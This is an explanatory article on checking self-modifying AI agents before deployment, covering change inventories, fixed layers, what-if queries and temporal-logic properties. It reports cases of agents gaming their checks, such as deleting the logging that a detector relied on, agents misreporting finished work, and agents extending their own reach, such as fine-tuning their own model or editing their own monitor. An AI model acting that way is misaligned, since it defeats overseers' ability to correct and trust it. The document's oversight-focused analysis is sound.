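# Checking the alternative behaviours of self-modifying AI systems before deployment

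## What self-modifying systems are and what an overseer can ask about them

A self-modifying AI system is one that can change the prompts, code or weights that determine its own later behaviour. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that programs that alter their own instructions while they run have a long history in computer science, where they served as an alternative to if-then branches. A human had normally worked out beforehand which instruction in those programs would change, and into what. A large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and code, can write changes that nobody planned. An *agent* is a large language model combined with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. An agent with write access to its own files can rewrite itself.

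A *rewrite* is one change that the system makes, or proposes to make, to itself. A *version* is the system as it stands between two rewrites, and a *successor* is a version that results from rewriting an earlier one. The *overseer* is the person, team or body that must decide whether the system may go into service, or whether a rewrite may take effect. These decisions are difficult because the system may rewrite itself after testing, so the version in use may not be the one that passed the tests.

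Researchers mostly call these systems "self-evolving agents", but they disagree about which systems qualify. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an agent that changes its parameters, context, tools or structure in response to its own experience in order to perform better later. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions. Some signal of success must guide the changes, the changes must last beyond the session, and the agent must decide when and what to change without a human approving each step. These conditions exclude an agent that only saves every conversation to memory and a model that people help to tune.

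Both exclusions are unhelpful for an overseer. Indiscriminate saving still changes what the agent does later, and a system that proposes rewrites and waits for approval is exactly the kind that gives the overseer a decision to make.

### What a rewrite can change

Lin and colleagues write the state of an agent at step t as θ_t = (M_t, C_t, T_t, W_t): the model's weights, the text it works from, its tools, and the structure that ties these together. The next version is then

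θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, τ_t, r_t)

Here τ_t is the record of what the agent saw and did during step t, r_t is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that turns all this into an updated system. Because each update depends on τ_t, later versions depend on what happens after deployment as well as on the starting version, so two copies of one version used at different companies can become different systems. The procedure f can also be part of θ, which makes oversight harder. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code base, in which the procedure for making changes can be edited like everything else.

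The lightest rewrites change prompts and memory, the text that the model reads before it acts. The agent Reflexion, for instance, stores written critiques of its own attempts as memories for later ones. Other rewrites change the *harness*, the code that calls the model, supplies its tools and runs its commands. Live-SWE-agent, listed in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), starts with only a command line and writes new tools while it works on a task. The heaviest rewrites change the weights, the numbers inside the model that are set during training. Self-rewarding language models generate their own training examples, score them, and train on the result.

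The border between prompt and code is partly a convention. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* counts the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) as part of the harness. Lin and colleagues instead separate text that the model reads from code that a computer executes. Their division suits an overseer better because text and code are checked in different ways. An overseer can read a changed sentence and compare two program files line by line, but has no comparable way to read billions of slightly altered weights.

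An overseer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore the old version whole, but it is hard to remove one training update from the middle of a series and keep the later ones. The first case is an exception to Lin and colleagues' further claim that a change to the weights, unlike a change to text, can't be rolled back precisely.

Checks on one part of the system also become outdated when another part changes. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), new weights change how the model fails, which makes earlier checks of the harness obsolete. Edits to the harness change what the model sees during further training. An overseer who approved a harness in March therefore has to check it again after a weight update in April, even if its code is unchanged.

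### Why a test of one version does not settle the matter

Rewrites can make a system worse at what the overseer tested. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B refused requests for harmful code. It initially refused 99.4% of them. The agent then worked through three rounds of ordinary software repair tasks, distilling strategies from its past attempts. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights had not changed, and nobody had attacked it or supplied it with harmful material.

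This is one agent on one benchmark, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about other systems. The decline itself is less likely to be a fluke, because Shao and colleagues also found that safety scores fell in every model they tested that had trained on data it generated itself. One of these was Absolute-Zero, in which a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. When they repeated the Absolute-Zero training and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps, the scores drifted downwards.

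An overseer could run the same tests again after every rewrite. This would have caught the coding agent, but not the failure that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Their agents had to check permission before carrying out protected actions. Language models repeatedly rewrote the agents' code to make it cheaper to run, and each rewrite had to pass a full set of tests.

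A natural way to reduce permission checks is to store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes version. Such a program passes every test with fewer checks. The researchers then changed the service so that permission could also depend on a grant held further upstream. Someone could now revoke that grant without changing the token, and a program relying on its stored answer would continue to act without permission.

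Of the 24 versions that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 acted unsafely under the new arrangement. The original programs, which checked afresh on every request, stayed correct. Versions edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept the new mechanism out of every earlier test. The experiment therefore shows that a rewrite can pass full testing and still carry a hidden failure, but it does not measure how common such rewrites are in practice.

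*DoppelVet* (2026) calls the underlying problem "verifier equivalence", which occurs when two updates give a checker identical evidence but lead to different safety outcomes. The stored answer and the fresh check were such a pair while the service stayed unchanged. Repeating the old tests would never have distinguished them, so an overseer has to ask about conditions that the tests did not include.

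### What a what-if query can vary

A *what-if query* asks what the system would do, or would have done, if something specified were different. That something can be the input, the environment, the code, or the choice of rewrite, and the study by Zhang and colleagues includes all four. No procedure can answer every such query about every program, a limit called undecidability, but many individual queries can be answered.

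Their hidden tests varied the input by sending new streams of requests to the same programs. The upstream grant varied the environment, meaning whatever the system acts on or depends on without being part of it. They varied the code by running the original program beside the optimised one under the same events. They also varied which rewrite took effect, by giving two selection rules the same failed program, two proposed replacements and test results.

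An overseer can ask what would happen if a system had different code or if it chose a different rewrite. Both questions involve running a different program. For a question about code, the overseer substitutes a particular program and examines how it behaves. A question about rewrites also requires following the system through later edits, because the program it adopts is usually the starting point for the next one. Zhang and colleagues found that, given identical failures, editors restored safety more often when they worked from the original implementation than from the failed one, though the advantage varied between editors.

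### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

Questions about the same system can also differ in kind, and an answer to one kind can be wrong for another. For example, a commuter might take the bus to work on some days and the train on others.

A woman's colleague notices that she arrives on time whenever she takes the bus. Today she is on the bus, so the colleague expects her to be on time. This is plain *prediction*, because the colleague assumes that an observed pattern will continue.

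Now suppose she asks whether she will be on time tomorrow if she makes herself take the bus. This is an *interventional query*, a question about what will happen if somebody makes a change now. The colleague's pattern may not help answer it, because perhaps she takes the bus only on days when she wakes early, and waking early is what gets her in on time. If she oversleeps tomorrow and takes the bus anyway, she could be late.

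The third question comes after the event. This morning she took the train, which stood for forty minutes behind a broken signal, and she was late. Would she have been on time if she had taken the bus? This is a *counterfactual query*. It is about this particular morning, so the answer should use what is known about it, such as when she left home and how the traffic was on the bus route, and not just her average record on buses.

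An overseer can mistake a correlation in an agent's logs for the effect of changing the agent's behaviour. Suppose the logs show fewer accidents when the agent acted without asking permission, but it skipped asking only for temporary files. The logs are then good evidence of how often it will have accidents if its habits stay the same, but they don't show what would happen if it stopped asking altogether. Structural causal models, the standard mathematics for such questions, are designed largely to distinguish the three kinds of question.

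Before deployment, the questions that matter are mostly interventional. The overseer wants to know what will happen if they take an action such as releasing a version, accepting a rewrite or granting a permission. They can't yet ask counterfactual questions about a deployed run because there hasn't been one.

After recording a test run, an overseer can ask counterfactual questions about it, which help assign blame for a bad result. If a test ends badly after the system rewrites itself five times, the overseer can ask whether it would still have ended badly without the third rewrite.

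The recording has to be thorough, though. The overseer needs the inputs, the environment's responses and, ideally, the random choices too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so if a repeat uses fresh random choices, any difference from the original run may not be due to the change being tested. Even a full recording is not enough once the altered system does something the original did not, because the environment would have responded differently and the recording doesn't contain that response.

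Zhang and colleagues avoided the difficulty in their selection-rule comparison by stopping before later edits could diverge. They held the failed program, the proposals and the test results fixed, changed only the rule, and looked at what would run next.

### The maintenance agent

A small invented example lets us compare methods on the same problem. A maintenance agent looks after a company's computer systems and handles jobs one after another. 2% of the jobs include a deletion that should not happen, such as deleting a folder that looks abandoned but holds the only copy of something.

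Under rule A the agent asks a human before it deletes anything. The human catches 95% of the wrongful deletions and lets the rest through. Under rule B the agent deletes without asking, so nobody catches any. A rewrite can replace rule A with rule B. This might happen when the agent is told to work faster, since asking takes time. The overseer asks whether a run of 50 jobs stays free of wrongful deletions.

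Each way of varying the situation gives a different query about this agent:

| What varies | Query |
|---|---|
| Input | What if more than 2% of the jobs contain a wrongful deletion? |
| Environment | What if the human is overworked and catches fewer of them? |
| Code | What if rule B is in force from the first job? |
| Choice of rewrite | What if the agent may replace A with B partway through the run? |

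All of these are about the future, so they are interventional. For a counterfactual query, the overseer needs a recorded run. Suppose the agent worked through 50 test jobs under rule A, and the human stopped a deletion at job 31. Would the folder have survived that run if the agent had switched to rule B at job 20? The recording is enough to answer this, because the deletion was already under way when the human stopped it. It is much harder to say what jobs 32 to 50 would have looked like with the folder gone.

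### How far AI systems take part in their own development in late 2026

AI systems now do a large share of the work of building their successors, under human direction. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase as of May 2026. People still chose the goals and judged the results, and Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" on fully autonomous self-improvement.

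In September the company followed with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Claude was leading 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, as ABC News explained in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). None of the measured work was fully autonomous. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and used Claude to study how they get done and rate the degree of automation. This is not ideal evidence, because the company used its own model to rate that model's contribution.

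In the same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. ABC News reported that the company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

The one outside check comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and a figure of 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping human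 researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. METR had more access than outsiders usually get, but in the group's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

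## Listing what the system can change and what stays fixed

An overseer can't answer a what-if query without knowing what the system can change. Every such query changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, but a self-modifying system may change the rest too. Suppose the overseer of the maintenance agent asks how often a job will end in a wrongful deletion. If the agent can't change rule A, the answer is one job in 1,000, because 2% of jobs contain a wrongful deletion and the human misses 5% of those. If the agent can replace rule A with rule B, the answer could be as high as one in 50.

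The first step is therefore an inventory of everything the system can alter and of the *fixed layer*, the part of the set-up that the system cannot change, such as the evaluator, the logs and the permissions. People can still change the fixed layer, and the overseer needs to know when they do.

The inventory can reasonably take its headings from Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which describes self-improving systems by what an update changes, what feedback guides it, what later versions inherit, and what control remains outside the system. Inheritance is the easiest of these to overlook, because most of the files a coding agent writes are ordinary work output. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a change as a change to the agent only if the agent keeps it and uses it in later work, even later in the same task. A helper script that the agent keeps and runs again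 next week therefore needs an entry in the inventory, but one that it deletes when it finishes a job does not.

Job descriptions are a poor guide to what belongs on the list. Permissions are a better one, provided the overseer follows them all the way. Let R₀ be everything the agent can write to directly, and let each further set be

R_{k+1} = R_k ∪ {everything that something in R_k can write to}

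The overseer keeps expanding the set of things the agent can change until a step adds nothing new. For example, if an agent is allowed to edit a script that the company's scheduler runs every night with an administrator's rights, the agent can change everything an administrator can. The fixed layer is everything that affects the agent's behaviour but is outside the final set.

### Agents that edit their own code

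The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a good system to practise on because its designers describe in some detail what it can change and what stays fixed. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results instead of proof.

The system starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round produces one new agent. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature that would help, and writes it into its code. The new agent enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, since otherwise it could not produce successors.

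Tests are expensive, so each new agent is tested in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from open-source Python projects, an agent first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can edit code at all. It continues to a total of 200 only if it solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The changes behind these gains were mostly practical, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or having it make several attempts and using a model to choose the best.

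In choosing parents, the system favours agents with high scores and few children. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, use a simple version of this rule in their own system:

w = q / (1 + n)

Here q is an agent's score, n is the number of its children, and w is its weight in the draw. An agent that scores 0.40 and has three children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 0.20 and has none gets 0.20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be the next parent. An overseer who examines only the current best agent may therefore not be able to predict the next version. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. The whole archive belongs in the inventory, because the next version can descend from any agent in it.

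The fixed layer of the Darwin Gödel Machine includes the language model, the upkeep of the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Every agent also runs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can affect. It is less clear whether the tests are fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues confine rewrites to the agent's own Python code in their safety discussion, but in their ethics statement they give the scope as that code "and evaluation harnesses". An agent that can edit the program that scores it can raise its score without improving, so an overseer would have to establish whether agents can edit the tests before relying on the results.

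An evaluator can also fail without any change to its code if it depends on evidence that the agent produces. In a side experiment, the same researchers used the system to reduce cases in which a model claims to have run a tool that it never ran. Their detector looked for special markers in the agent's logs. One variant earned a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, but the underlying problem remained. An inventory therefore has to cover both the evaluator and the route by which evidence reaches it.

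The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) can change more of itself. It can edit its full code base, including its prompts, its tools and the helper agents it calls on, but the model's weights stay fixed. Over 15 rounds, its score on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, rose from 17% to 53%. The score jumped from 27% in round 13 to 53% in round 14, so one version's score is a poor guide to the next version's.

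A second language model checks each run every 30 seconds by default and can cancel it. Robeyns and colleagues list this monitor among their main safeguards, and it is useful for stopping an agent that is stuck in a loop. But the monitor is part of the code that the agent may rewrite, so it is weak protection against a bad rewrite. The same code base also holds two of the benchmarks, so the agent could change those too. An overseer could fix both problems with little effort by running separate copies of the monitor and the benchmarks where the agent can't modify them.

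The formula that selects the best version also deserves an entry, because it determines which rewrites survive:

U = 0.5 s + 0.25 (1 − c/10) + 0.25 (1 − t/300)

Here s is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, c is the cost in dollars (capped at 10), and t is the time in seconds (capped at 300). An agent that runs out of time loses half its total. A rewrite that drops a safety check and saves 60 seconds per task would add 0.25 × 60/300 = 0.05 to the total, as much as raising the benchmark score by ten percentage points. The formula penalizes dropping the check only if one of the benchmarks tests for it. The same pressure could turn rule A into rule B.

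### The boundary in a system with users

Both of these agents are research prototypes that rewrite themselves against benchmarks, whereas MOSS rewrites software that people are using. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the system to OpenClaw, an agent that people reach through chat services such as Slack and Discord. They argue that comparable products can change only text, such as prompts, memory and written skills, and so can't repair faults in the harness. For example, a new prompt can't fix code that delivers messages to the wrong place.

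MOSS collects parts of conversations that went badly by scanning recent sessions and letting users flag them. A separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, then locates the fault, plans a repair, reviews the plan, writes the code and reviews it. MOSS builds the new version and replays the failed conversations in temporary copies of it. If the results are good enough and the user approves, MOSS switches to the new version, then goes back to the old one if the new one fails a health check. In one cycle, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. This shows that the process runs, but four tasks are too few to show how often its repairs are sound.

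A rewrite can change the harness code, the prompts, the skills and the memory. The order of the stages, the verdicts, the user's consent and the return to an old version are meant to stay fixed. Most of these protections look sound, since a supervising program on the host machine carries out the swap. However, the program that orders the stages and issues the verdicts runs inside the agent's own container, the package of software that each swap replaces, so it stays fixed only if something blocks edits to it. The user-facing agent also issues the commands that start and apply a rewrite, so an overseer should check that a program outside the agent enforces the user's consent.

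Returning to the old version also doesn't undo everything. Cai and colleagues keep the user's sessions, memory and credentials in separate storage so that they survive a swap. Going back would therefore restore the old code but leave whatever the failed version had written to memory.

The operator can also replace the outside coding agent that writes the changes. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compromised compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) can pass its flaw on to every later compiler it builds, even when the source code looks clean. *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* extends this worry to agents that write agents, and discusses whether trust should rest on the specification, the model's weights, the first agent in the line, or the environment it runs in. An inventory should therefore record which tool wrote each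 version.

### A fixed judge with changing tests

In Li and colleagues' system, agents write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agents may rewrite their workflow, prompts, tools and the logic that produces the rewrites. They cannot change the runtime, which decides success by checking and scoring their work.

The researchers assumed that an agent which rewrites code next to the scoring system can't be trusted to report its own results. The runtime ignores the agent's reports and rechecks every proof. It rejects proofs with placeholders for missing steps or extra commands that could substitute a different theorem. It runs the agent's code in separate processes on a copy of the workspace. If it detects a change to a protected file, it reverts or rejects the change and records it.

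Agents cannot edit the benchmark, but its tasks change under fixed rules that depend on the agents' results. After each generation, the runtime checks the results of the champion, the agent with the highest score. If the champion solves more than 30% of the current tasks, the runtime may retire some of the tasks that every agent in that generation solved. It replaces a retired task with a harder one if the champion solves at least 70% of the tasks at the retired task's level, and otherwise with a new task at the same level.

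Scores from different generations are then no longer comparable, so the researchers multiply each score by a difficulty coefficient c, which starts at 1. They run the champion on both the old and the new tasks and set

c_new = c_old × (old score / new score)

If the champion solved 40% of the old tasks and solves 32% of the new ones, c rises from 1 to 1.25, and its adjusted score stays at 0.40. Over the whole run, c reached 3.17. The weakness is that c depends on a single agent's results. If the champion by chance scores below its usual ability on the new tasks, c will be too high and will inflate the adjusted score of every later agent.

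For this reason, the results on 244 problems that the researchers kept out of the process are more informative. The first agent solved 12.7% of them. The best agent from the run with a changing benchmark solved 45.1%, and the best from a run with a fixed benchmark solved 32.0%. The advantage of changing the benchmark is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers tested only the top two agents from the fixed-benchmark run but more from the other run, which gave that run more chances to produce a high score.

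The agents can't write to this benchmark, but their behaviour changes it, so it doesn't fit neatly under either "can change" or "stays fixed" in an inventory. Such things need their own column, because an overseer who assumes they stay fixed will get wrong answers.

| System | What it can change | What is fixed | What an overseer should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including prompts, tools and workflow | Model, archive upkeep, choice of parents, sandbox | Whether agents can edit the scoring programs and the logs |
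| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its full code base, including its monitor | Model weights | Two benchmarks that sit in the agent's own code |
| MOSS | Harness code, prompts, skills, memory | Stage order, verdicts, consent, rollback | Control program inside the agent's container |
| Lean proof agents | Workflow, prompts, tools, rewriting logic | Lean, scoring, rules for updating the benchmark | Tasks that shift with the agents' success |

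### How much to fix

Designers decide what a system can change and what stays fixed, and their choices vary widely. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent with wide scope, placed inside a neural network's training run. The agent can change the data, the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the network's architecture, and it builds its own tools for making these changes. Some designers also let the standard of success change. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, described by Li and colleagues, the evaluators evolve together with the agents because the system is for tasks that may have no settled right answer.

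Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest giving a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. A later design, the Statistical Gödel Machine, has a protected layer of this kind.

A larger fixed layer lets an overseer settle more queries in advance, since fewer things can change. The serious argument against it is that it also rules out some useful repairs. If Cai and colleagues are right that many faults are in the harness, an agent allowed to edit only its prompts will keep making the same mistakes until a person intervenes. That is a reason to let the agent rewrite the harness, but it is no reason to let it rewrite the tests, the logs or the approval step. The Lean agents improved a great deal without changing their judge.

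### When the model turns out to be changeable

All four systems in the table keep the model's weights fixed, but weights can change even when an agent's job has nothing to do with training. The security company Irregular tested such a case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026. One instance of an open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download) powered a coding agent. Another instance of the same model powered an application that turned plain-language requests into an invented query language. The coding agent was responsible for maintaining this application.

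The application got every test query wrong at the start. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some evaluation tools, training utilities, the model's weights and the deployment process.

The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem. It *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further on new examples) and deployed it. The new model then powered both the application and every future instance of the agent.

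Access to training tools and weights made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning, while a clear application-level fix made them less likely to propose it. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or files suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. The updated model could absorb sensitive information during training and reproduce it later without access to the original source. In one demonstration, the update removed a refusal the model had learned. Both kinds of change affected everything that ran on the shared model, including services unrelated to the original complaint.

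The researchers set up this situation deliberately and gave the agent everything it needed, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary companies. It is still good evidence about how to draw up an inventory. An overseer who went by the agent's task would have listed the application's code as changeable and the model as fixed. Tracing the permissions would have shown that the agent could reach the training tools and, through them, the weights of the model it ran on. Each permission had a legitimate use, and nobody had decided that the agent should be able to replace its own model, but together the permissions allowed it.

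Taking away the training tools would help, but an agent can still edit weights directly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports experiments in which a model edited its own weights. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code, a coding agent, access to the weights of a different, much smaller model. The agent wrote new abilities directly into the network as added parts that stay at exactly zero unless their trigger appears. On unrelated text, the altered model computed the same thing as the original.

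An overseer who tested such a model on ordinary text would see no difference. A much better check is to compare the files using a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The inventory should count the weights as changeable whenever the agent can write to the file that holds them, whatever other tools it has.

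### An inventory for the maintenance agent

The maintenance agent from the previous section needs the same treatment. By default it can change anything stored on the company's computer systems. Here is what an inventory might look like after the overseer has moved a few things out of the way:

| Item | Can the agent change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A or rule B | Yes | The rule is a sentence in the agent's own instructions |
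| Notes and summaries it carries from job to job | Yes | The agent writes them |
| Scripts it has written and kept | Yes | It reuses them on later jobs |
| Server settings and scheduled tasks | Yes, through its tools | Looking after them is its job |
| Model weights | No | An outside supplier hosts the model and has agreed not to change the version without notice |
| List of people who may approve deletions | No | The overseer moved it to an account that the agent can't write to |
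| Logs | No | A separate account keeps a copy |
| The agent's permissions | No | Another administrator controls them |
| Share of wrongful deletions the human catches | Only by influence | Many requests, or vague ones, may make the human less careful |
| Share of jobs with a wrongful deletion | Only by influence | Earlier clean-ups affect which folders look abandoned |

Three of the "No" entries would be "Yes" if the company had set up its systems carelessly. The agent could edit the list of approvers and the logs if they were stored on the servers it maintains. If the company ran the model on its own machines, the agent would be in much the same position as the one in Irregular's experiment.

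The company could also redesign the first row. At present the command that deletes a folder works whether or not anybody has approved it, and only the agent's instructions tell it to ask. If the company made the command itself require approval, a rewrite could still replace rule A with rule B, but the agent could no longer delete anything without approval. A human would then have to review every deletion, including those of temporary files, unless the company also wrote exceptions into the command. The example leaves the rule where a rewrite can change it, and holds the two shares at 95% and 2% except where a query changes them.

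### Signs that an inventory is incomplete

The simplest check is to compare the inventory with the agent's actual permissions. If the agent's account can write to forty locations and the inventory lists only thirty of them, the overseer has another ten to look into. Shared components deserve particular attention because changing one for a single purpose will affect everything else that uses it.

A restore test can reveal changeable items missing from the list. The overseer restores every item on the list from a saved copy and repeats the original tests enough times to allow for randomness in the model's answers. If the agent still behaves differently from before, something not on the list has changed. Sometimes the hash of a supposedly fixed file also no longer matches, which means that somebody or something can write to it.

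Text the agent leaves for itself is easy to miss because it looks like a by-product of the work. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in September that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks.

Each entry in the inventory should come from the permissions and the files, not from the agent's account of what it has changed. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An overseer can still ask the agent what it has changed, since the answer may point to something worth checking. If the agent's account doesn't match the files, the overseer should find out why before relying on the logs or the test scores.

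## Stating the question as a property of behaviour over time

With an inventory in hand, the overseer knows what can change but still has to decide exactly what to check. "Is the agent still safe after a rewrite?" is too vague for any checking method. These four questions about the maintenance agent are more specific:

1. Does the agent ever delete anything without approval?
2. If rule B is in force from the first job, is a run of 50 jobs at least 95% likely to stay free of wrongful deletions?
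3. Does a new version ever do something that the old version would have refused to do?
4. In the recorded test run, where a human stopped a deletion at job 31, would the folder have survived if the agent had switched to rule B at job 20?

All four questions concern *dynamic properties*, which describe how behaviour unfolds over time rather than a single output. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such properties. Each question needs a different variety of it, and translating the questions reveals choices that are easy to miss in the English wording.

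### Runs, labels and the basic operators

A temporal formula is true or false of a *run*, a sequence of steps. At each step certain *labels* hold, such as *del* (the agent deletes something) or *ok* (a human approves a deletion). The overseer chooses the labels, and a formula can only refer to things that have one. The overseer also chooses what counts as a step, which should be a single action for question 1 and a whole job for question 2.

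Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. The definitions here follow Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | refused → X ¬del: if a human has just refused, the agent deletes nothing at the next step |
| F φ | φ holds eventually | F done: the agent eventually finishes the job |
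| G φ | φ always holds | G ¬bad: the agent never makes a wrongful deletion |
| φ U ψ | φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does hold at some point | ¬del U ok: the agent deletes nothing until a human approves, and a human does approve |
| φ W ψ | The same, except that ψ may never hold | ¬del W ok: the agent deletes nothing unless and until a human approves |

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

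The last row of the table looks like a translation of question 1, but it isn't. If a human approves the deletion of one temporary file on Monday morning, ¬del W ok is satisfied for good, and the agent may delete whatever it likes from then on. The requirement has to begin afresh with each job:

G (start → (¬del W ok))

Here *start* marks the beginning of a job. This works if each job contains at most one deletion. If a job could contain several deletions, the overseer would need labels that match each approval to a particular one.

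LTL can't express some properties, such as the requirement that a second person review every other job, because it can't distinguish odd-numbered jobs from even-numbered ones. An extension called QPTL can express this requirement.

### Possibility and probability

A system satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its runs does, so LTL is poorly suited to questions about what remains possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) treats the future as a branching tree and puts a quantifier before each time operator. A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". EF ruleB means that the agent could at some point adopt rule B. AG EF ruleA means that the agent can always get back to rule A, whatever has happened so far. An overseer who wants rewrites to be reversible needs the second formula, though an agent can satisfy it and still almost never go back.

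LTL and CTL can each express properties that the other can't. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of requiring that a program be able to terminate, though it need not always do so, which CTL can express and LTL can't. The LTL formula F G ¬rewrite, which means that the agent eventually stops rewriting itself for good, has no equivalent in CTL.

Question 2 calls for PCTL, a probabilistic relative of CTL. Its operator P compares the probability of a property with a threshold. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that must reach its goal by a deadline without hitting obstacles. For the maintenance agent the formula is

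P≥0.95 [ G≤50 ¬bad ]

Each step is now one job, with step 0 before the first job. The formula is true if the probability of 50 jobs without a wrongful deletion is at least 0.95.

The overseer puts the "if" of question 2 into the model, not into this formula, by describing an agent that follows rule B from the start. The overseer can then use the same formula to answer other what-if questions by changing the share of jobs with a wrongful deletion, or the share that the human catches. If the agent may choose when to switch rules, the probability has to reach 0.95 for every way of choosing. With PCFTL, an extension of PCTL covered in the next section, the overseer can write the change into the formula itself.

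### Safety, liveness and deadlines

A single short run can show that the agent violates the property in question 1, because it is a *safety property*, which rules out something bad. Clarkson and Schneider use a definition from earlier work by Alpern and Schneider, which requires that an observer can detect the bad thing in finite time and that nothing later can remedy it. A *liveness property* requires something good, which must remain possible whatever has happened so far. "The agent eventually finishes every job" is a liveness property, and no test can refute it, because an agent that has been stuck for a week might still finish tomorrow.

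Every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, ¬del U ok combines ¬del W ok (safety) with F ok (liveness). An overseer who writes U where W belongs will therefore fail a careful agent if a human never answers its request.

Deadlines make liveness properties testable. "The agent finishes every job within 20 steps" is a safety property, since a job that is still open at step 21 refutes it. If a property covers only a fixed number of jobs, as G≤50 ¬bad does, testers can also confirm that a run satisfies it, because the first 50 jobs show whether it holds for that run. This is a good reason to include a numerical limit in any property the overseer intends to test. The limit should reflect a real need, not just the length of run that the testing budget allows.

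If the agent wrongly deletes a folder and a backup restores it an hour later, G ¬bad is still false, because the property forbids the deletion itself. An overseer who would accept a temporary loss should instead require that every lost folder be restored within a set time, such as a day.

### Comparing two versions

Question 3 can't be tested from the new version's log alone. Suppose the log records that the new version deleted a folder. To find out whether the old version would have refused, the overseer also needs a run of the old version on the same job. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property sorts single runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a hyperproperty sorts whole sets of runs. A limit on average running time is another example, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

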